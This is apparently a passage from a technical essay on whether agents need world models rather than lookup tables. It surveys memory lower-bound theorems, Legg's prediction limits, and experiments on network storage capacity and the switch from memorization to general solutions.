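Suppose that in two environments, any good policy for some goal reaches a certain state with probability at least ρ. No action in that state is good in both environments, and in each one, a good action is worth at least g more than any action that isn't good. The agent reaches the state within T steps and discounts rewards by a factor γ per step. If its loss ε is less than ½ργ^T g in every environment, then its memory on reaching that state must have different probability distributions in the two.

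The proof relies on the fact that the agent's memory and goal determine how likely it is to take each action. With a loss of ε, the agent takes a bad action with probability at most ε/(ργ^t g), where t is when it reaches the state. It therefore nearly always picks actions in one environment that it hardly ever picks in the other, which would be impossible if its memories were alike. For example, if ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, t = 10, g = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the probability of a bad action is at most 11%. An observer who saw only the agent's memory at that point could guess which of the two environments the agent was in with at least 89% accuracy.

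The agent needs to remember only a little to act well in a single state, because at most A environments can have completely different good actions there. It may need to remember more on a longer route. Suppose a route passes j forks, each with a switch that reverses the controls, and the agent sees all the switches once, at the start. It must then remember j bits, which is exactly log₂ E, because the switch settings give E = 2^j environments.

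Nayebi's result about pairs of histories that call for opposite bets gives a similar limit for agents that do well only on average. Suppose the odds are at least 75% one way after one history and 75% the other way after its partner. If the average loss is 2%, the agent's memory fails to distinguish two such histories in at most 6% of all the combinations tested.

### Decoding the dynamics from memory

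An agent can know which environment it is in without knowing how that environment works. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can also decode transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only under stronger conditions. They add artificial goals whose values depend only on the next state. If a goal is worth 1 when the next state is room 4 and 0 otherwise, the value of an action is the probability that it leads to room 4. The memory must determine the value of every action for every such goal to within an error v. An observer can then decode the effects of each action in the current state to within 2(v + s), where s measures how well the artificial goals cover the differences the observer cares about.

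These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, since the values are transition probabilities or averages over them. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent stores the probabilities. The proof constructs the decoder by choosing one example history for each memory state and copying in the true transition probabilities that apply after that history. An agent that acts from tables and remembers only its current state and its environment's index meets the conditions perfectly, because anyone who knows all E environments can look up the probabilities from the state and the index. The agent's memory takes log₂ S + log₂ E bits, and the transition model is in the decoder.

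### A fork with hidden controls

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the environments the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. An agent that has no memory and doesn't act at random can succeed in at most half of the cases, because for a given goal it always uses the same control at the fork.

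The researchers trained eight copies of each of six agents for 5,000 episodes. Recurrent agents use a neural network that updates an internal memory at every step. The third column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could identify the controls from an agent's internal state when the agent returned to the fork. The last column shows how often a decoder mispredicted the next position at the fork. The number in brackets is the error rate of a guess that ignores the internal state.

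| Agent | Success | Controls identified | Decoder errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% (28%) |
| Last three positions and two actions | 88% | 97% | 33% (47%) |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% (46%) |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% (48%) |
| No memory, but knows the controls | 100% | – | 0% (50%) |
| Recurrent, and knows the controls | 78% | – | 0% (52%) |

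When the agents first arrived at the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. It succeeded only after an agent had tried an arm and come back, as expected if the memory contains what the agent learned from the attempt. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it would have got by always choosing one button, because the contradictory training signals often left it wavering at the fork. Knowing the controls in advance hardly helped the recurrent agents, so they probably failed because they are hard to train.

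The experiment also shows that indexing a table by history wastes storage. The grid has ten squares and five actions, so a table for all combinations of three positions and two actions could have 25,000 rows per goal, while a table indexed by the current position and one remembered bit needs 20.

### When a finite table runs out

An agent with a finite lookup table will eventually face a case the table doesn't cover. A theorem from Dovetail's research fellowship uses this limit to infer something about an agent's internal structure from its behaviour, which is the aim of the agent structure problem.

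The theorem is about a sequence of ever larger environments, each with a finite list of starting states and goals. It concerns how fast the sum of the agent's chances of success over the whole list grows. A lookup table here gives an action for finitely many combinations of history and goal, and one default action for everything else. Its rows involve only a finite number c of combinations of starting state and goal, and in all the others the agent takes the default action at every step. The agent's total is therefore at most c higher than that of an agent that always takes the default action.

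The same argument works for a series of separate buildings. Suppose the first has two rooms in a row, the next has three, and so on, and each task is to get from one room to another in the same building. A table that covers all buildings of up to 100 rooms, and defaults to "right" in larger ones, succeeds at all 333,300 tasks in the buildings it covers. In larger buildings, it succeeds only when the goal is to the right. Across all buildings of up to 1,000 rooms, it succeeds at 50.05% of tasks, compared with 50% for always going right.

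If an agent's total grows faster than that of every default action, the agent can't be a lookup table of this kind, and at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. The theorem assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and acts according to the state in which it stops. For each of the two actions, some of the inputs must have more symbols than the machine has states. Reading one of those inputs takes the machine through some state twice, so there is a loop on the way to each action.

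Under the theorem, these count as at least two loops, but they may be the same loop. For example, a machine that alternates between two internal states with every symbol has only one loop, yet it can give one response to inputs of even length and another to inputs of odd length.

This is very weak evidence of agency. Even a lookup table has one loop, where the machine stays in one state while it reads an input that has no row. In the row of rooms, the rule "go right if the goal has the higher number, and left otherwise" needs only three states if the machine reads the digits of the two numbers in pairs. The states record whether the goal's number is so far equal to, higher than or lower than the current room's. The rule succeeds in every building without a map or search.

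The proof also supports a stronger result than the theorem, which compares only rates of growth. Always going right succeeds at half of the tasks, so its total grows at the same rate as a perfect agent's, up to a constant factor, and the theorem doesn't apply. But the rule's lead over each default action grows without limit, while a table's lead over its own default can't exceed c, so the rule isn't a table. Neither version rules out tables for a fixed family of environments, because a large enough table can match any other policy there.

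### A lower limit for every agent

An older theorem about prediction sets a limit on agents of all kinds. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read an endless sequence of zeros and ones and predict each symbol before it appears. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, which for a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant.

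The proof constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its predictions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor. The predictor learns every sequence of complexity at most n but gets every symbol of this one wrong, so this sequence's complexity must be greater than n. The predictor's complexity therefore can't be much less than n.

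Little more than n bits are also enough. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so the number of them that produce endless sequences fits in n + 1 bits. A predictor that stores this number can run all the programs side by side until that many have produced enough symbols, then follow one that agrees with the sequence so far. Here too, the storage grows with the logarithm of the number of environments. But Legg also proves that for large n, probably from about 1,000, no one can prove within a given formal system that any particular program has this ability.

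A long description doesn't by itself make a predictor powerful. Suppose a predictor uses a table of predictions for a finite number of beginnings of sequences and predicts 0 in all other cases. However large the table is, the predictor learns only the sequences that end in endless zeros. The rule "always predict 0" learns exactly the same sequences, so neither can learn 010101….

Legg extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will earn rewards. For any fixed agent, whether it uses tables, a model or something else, there is an environment that it can't learn and whose shortest description is barely longer than the agent's. For example, a one-megabyte planner can't learn at least one of the environments that a program slightly larger than one megabyte can produce.

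The limit is less restrictive for the environments that agents are likely to face. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random digits followed by endless zeros, and the sequences that require complex predictors take an extremely long time to compute. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. The program runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each before predicting the next symbol. For environments that run at a reasonable speed, the theorem therefore sets no lower limit on an agent's storage. But the short program is far too slow to use. Predicting the next symbol after 100 symbols would mean running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 2²⁰² steps in total.

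## Whether storage limits push trained networks from tables to shared models

The counts so far compare descriptions that a designer could write out. A neural network's contents come from training instead, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its answers. The number of bits used isn't normally measured during this process, so experiments are needed to find out whether networks switch from tables to shared models at the sizes the counts suggest.

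### How many tables fit in a network

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can store per parameter. They trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 symbols, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Such a string takes 704 bits to write out because it has no pattern to shorten it. They measured how much a trained network had stored by how many bits its predictions saved in writing out all the strings. As the number of strings grew, the saving leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

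At 3.6 bits per parameter, a million parameters can hold roughly 77,000 of the 46-bit policy tables for 20 states and five actions.

Other experiments give lower rates. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter for facts seen 1,000 times during training, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and measured 0.78 bits per parameter. This rate may be the better guide for policy tables, which also attach a label, the action, to each combination of goal and state. It would reduce the 77,000 tables to about 17,000.

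The next table converts some of the earlier sizes into parameters at both rates, again with five actions.

| What the network stores | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits | Parameters at 0.78 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense model, 20 states | 15,200 | 4,200 | 19,000 |
| A million policy tables, 20 states | 46 million | 13 million | 60 million |
| Deterministic model, a million states | 100 million | 28 million | 130 million |
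| One policy table per state, a million states | 2.3 trillion | 640 billion | 3 trillion |

These figures are a rough ceiling, and they apply only to a network that stores every entry separately. Real policy tables have patterns, and a network that uses them can fit more tables into the same space. But Morris and colleagues count partial knowledge, so a network that has stored half the information in each of 150,000 tables reaches the same total as one that has stored 75,000 perfectly. The first network would often choose the wrong action. Their networks also trained for a million steps on the exact strings, whereas an agent that learns from rewards has to discover the right entries. The rate isn't a hard physical limit, since training may miss better ways of using the parameters.

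Morris and colleagues then trained networks on real text, where general patterns are useful. As the datasets grew, the error on new text began to fall only once the training text held more information than the network could store. One theory they mention is that a network without room to memorize each example has to share information between examples, which is the storage argument applied to training. However, text doesn't divide neatly into tasks, so most tests of the argument use artificial problems.

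### Thousands of regression problems

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network saw a series of examples, each with eight random inputs and their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict the sum for the next eight inputs. The researchers fixed the number of tasks before training but generated new examples throughout.

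A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can store the weights of every training task and average them, giving more influence to tasks that better fit the examples so far. Or it can calculate the weights from the examples by ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any task and needs no stored list. The two methods give different answers on new tasks, so the researchers could tell which one a network resembled.

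The network performed like the stored list with up to about 64 tasks, then moved gradually towards ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. The researchers located a threshold in the number of tasks by training the network on more examples of each one. Below the threshold, the extra training made its predictions more like those of the stored list, and above it, more like those of ridge regression, even though the list would still have given a lower training error. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for their main network and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller one.

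Raventós and colleagues don't give the thresholds in bits, but a rough conversion is possible. At 8 bits per weight, a task takes 64 bits. Judging by their layers and widths, the main network has about 1.6 million parameters and the small one about 200,000. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the task lists at the thresholds would fill between 19% and 37% of either network's capacity. One would expect this if capacity set the threshold and the network needed the rest of its parameters for other work.

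Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation less well. Widening or deepening the small network raised its threshold, but widening the main network had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity matters only in small networks. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters close to zero, lowered the threshold without changing the number of parameters.

### A race between two solutions

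In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the capacity explanation directly. Their network learned a fixed collection of items, each with a random label of +1 or −1. Each prompt listed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of them without its label. The network could either recall the missing label from its parameters or copy it from the prompt. It learned to recall labels when the collection held far fewer than about 10,000 items, and to copy them when it held far more.

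Storing 10,000 labels takes only 10,000 bits. The part of the network that memorized them had almost 300,000 parameters, enough for about 230,000 bits even at the lower rate. Nguyen and Reddy also trained that part separately on up to 50,000 items, and its error shrank fast enough to show that it could store them all. The network therefore switched to copying long before it ran out of space.

The proposed explanation is that memorizing and copying compete during training. Both parts of the network learn from its errors, so once one part predicts the labels well, little error remains to train the other. The time needed to memorize the collection grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, while the time needed to learn copying doesn't depend on that number. With a small collection, the network therefore memorizes the items before it can learn to copy.

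This theory makes predictions that don't follow from a storage limit. Longer prompts make copying slower to learn, so the threshold should rise in proportion to the prompt length to the power 1.43. The measured power was 1.41, so doubling the prompt length multiplied the threshold by about 2.7 in networks of the same capacity. Close to the threshold, networks with the same amount of storage that differed only in their random starting parameters ended up with one solution or the other, with few cases in between.

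Nguyen and Reddy's analysis also provides a way to tell the two explanations apart in other systems by training the memorizing part alone. If that part never learns the whole collection, capacity is the limit; otherwise, learning speed is the explanation. Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other settings.

### Two thresholds for Markov chains

Storage limits do matter in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). The tasks were Markov chains with ten states, which are like controlled Markov processes with no choice of action. The network saw a sequence of states from one chain and predicted the next state. It could identify the chain and recall its transition probabilities, or it could count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

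With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them and never learned to count transitions. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, it learned to count first, but with enough training it went back to memorizing. Above 7,000, it apparently kept counting indefinitely. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long networks took to switch back, and another method gave about 5,000.

The first threshold depends on how fast the network learns the counting circuit relative to how fast it memorizes. When the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the threshold doubled, and when they sped up memorizing by giving the network each chain's identity, it rose tenfold. The second threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into probabilities lowered this threshold by a factor of ten.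 At 8 bits per probability, storing 94 chains takes 68,000 bits and storing 7,000 takes 5 million.

This experiment is the closest of these to the counts in earlier sections, because a memorized chain is a small transition model. The network that memorizes therefore stores world models, up to thousands of them, while the network that counts stores no chain's probabilities in its parameters and estimates them again from each new sequence. Adding tasks pushed the network from storing a list of models to using a method for learning them, which an agent needs if nobody tells it which environment it is in.

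Gibson and colleagues also examined the internal workings of the memorizing network. It compresses the sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain. When they replaced this list with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the second chain's probabilities. The structural sense of "world model" requires this kind of test. The list records which chain is likely rather than how the chain behaves, so it works like the index of a table. But the network only predicts, so the experiment can't show how an agent would store its goals or choose its actions.

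Two other papers find that the effect of adding tasks depends on the setup. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training on 10 tasks eventually increased the error on new tasks, while training on 100 steadily reduced it. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its own. Training on more tasks helped both do better on new tasks. This was the main effect for the learner that learns its own features, but the one with fixed features also became less accurate on its training tasks.

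### Size as a preference

A network may favour short descriptions even when it has room for long ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this idea into a formula. They treat a network as a mixture of a memorizing solution M and a general solution G. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of M is

γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2.

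ΔL is how much better M predicts the training data, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two solutions. The researchers estimate each complexity by compressing the solution's code and data with several ordinary compression programs and taking the size of the smallest file. The file for M grows with the number of tasks because it includes a list of them, while the file for G doesn't grow. The second term is therefore close to the comparison between tables and models in earlier sections, except that a longer description now puts a solution at a disadvantage instead of ruling it out.

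Early in training, N is small, so the second term dominates and the network uses the general solution. As N grows, the stored list's better fit matters more, and the network may switch to memorizing. More tasks delay the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. If the two solutions give almost the same predictions, the network may never switch.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants, α, β and γ, to networks from 11 training runs. The fitted formula predicted the networks' behaviour well, including under conditions not used for the fit. In the regression problems, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Wider networks memorized more, and the formula represents this with a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty on complexity.

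They also dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that networks trained on many tasks move only towards the general solution. Their own networks moved slowly towards the stored list even with many tasks. A network that uses a general solution at one point in training may therefore be moving towards a table.

The formula's good fit doesn't prove that networks respond to description length. The learning-speed theory predicts many of the same delays, since a longer list of tasks also takes longer to memorize. When Gibson and colleagues changed the learning speed without changing the list, the threshold moved, which description length alone doesn't explain. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed file size may be a poor measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement. Their formula also considers only two solutions, but an agent could use a policy table, a transition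 model or a simple rule that is neither.

### Agents trained on many tasks

Few of these experiments involve agents. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents to combine and transform objects, in the right order, to produce a goal object. Agents trained on more varied tasks lost less performance when the tasks changed. Over a longer series of changes, a little variety helped agents learn the new tasks, but a lot made learning harder.

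An agent that keeps working when its tasks change can't be relying only on stored answers to the old ones. But this experiment compares performance, which could improve because the agent has a transition model or because it has found a rule like the robot's "go clockwise towards higher numbers". The agents in Richens and colleagues' extraction experiment had transition models by design. Testing the counting argument on agents would require training the same network on more and more goals in one environment and checking at each stage whether it had stored policies, a model or a rule, which none of the studies described here does.

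### A map that saves no space

Networks can also learn shared structure when it saves no space. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the links of a large star-shaped graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. In the terms used earlier, the points are states and the list of links is a deterministic transition model.

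The researchers then gave the network the far end of a path and had it name the first point on the way there from the centre. A network that had stored only a list of links would have to trace the path back one link at a time, without writing down any of the steps. Training should hardly ever find the right way to combine that many lookups, because there are so many possible combinations. Yet after learning the answers for 75% of the paths, networks named the first point on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 points.

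They could do this because a transformer represents each point as a list of numbers, and points on the same path had ended up with similar lists. The network could replace the whole chain of lookups with a single comparison, matching the end of a path to the most similar of the centre's neighbours. These similarities appeared even in networks trained only on individual links, without any routes.

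A shortage of space can't be why the networks learned a geometry instead of a lookup table. They described each point with about 400 numbers, enough to store around 160,000 links as a table, and a star with 50,000 points has only about 100,000 links, counting each once in each direction. On small graphs, when the researchers froze these numbers so that no geometry could form, the same type of network memorized the links as a table. The table was also easier to learn, taking two training steps compared with about 100 for the geometry.

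Noroozizadeh and colleagues also argue that, for sparse graphs such as this star, a table of links takes at most twice as many bits as the geometry, and in some versions exactly as many. They found a partial explanation for the networks' preference for the geometry in a simpler two-layer network, where training by itself favours the broad structure of the graph over its details. It is still unknown why deeper networks prefer the geometry.

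The table of links and the geometry both describe the whole environment, so replacing one with the other isn't a switch from policies to a model. A policy table for the route task would have one entry per path, and the training answers included no entries for paths the network hadn't seen. The network must have derived those from the links it had learned. Finding that an agent has a map of its environment therefore doesn't show that a lack of space forced it to build one.

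The geometry is also only approximate, so a network that relies on it may output links that don't exist. And the star graph is artificial and has no chance events, so the result may not apply to an agent that has to weigh probabilities.

### When a shared model pays for its parameters

*MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a break-even calculation for a working system that stores memories instead of policies. The system is an agent that uses websites and records what it sees so that it can answer questions later. Pages change in predictable ways, so a shared model that predicts the next observation can shorten every record.

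The system turns each observation into a list of codes, and the model assigns a probability p to each code. Storing a code then takes log₂(1/p) bits, as with the corrections in Hermann and colleagues' static functions. The system leaves out a code and uses the model's best guess instead if that guess is unlikely to be wrong or a mistake would hardly affect later answers. In one benchmark, an observation took 7,100 bits as a plain list of codes, 3,500 with prediction, and 2,300 with the less important codes also left out. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

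The model's own parameters take up space too. With P parameters of 16 bits each and N stored transitions, the total per transition is

16P/N + R(P),

where R(P) is the average length of a record. Larger models make records shorter, but only slightly. With nothing left out, the average record shrank from about 4,510 bits to 4,070 across the range of model sizes.

For 10,000 transitions, total storage was smallest with a model of about 540,000 parameters, which adds 864 bits per transition. A model with 29 million parameters would add 46,400 bits per transition, more than ten times the length of the record itself. Even if it saved the full 440 bits per record, it would need about a million transitions to save as many bits as it takes to store. As the number of transitions grew, the model size that minimised total storage rose towards 29 million parameters.

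The calculation resembles the break-even count for policy tables, but a record of what happened on a website doesn't specify what to do next, so the figures can't be converted into a number of goals. Zeng and colleagues also found the model size that needed the least total storage by training several sizes and adding up the storage for each afterwards. Each model's number of parameters was fixed before training, so training couldn't adjust the trade-off.
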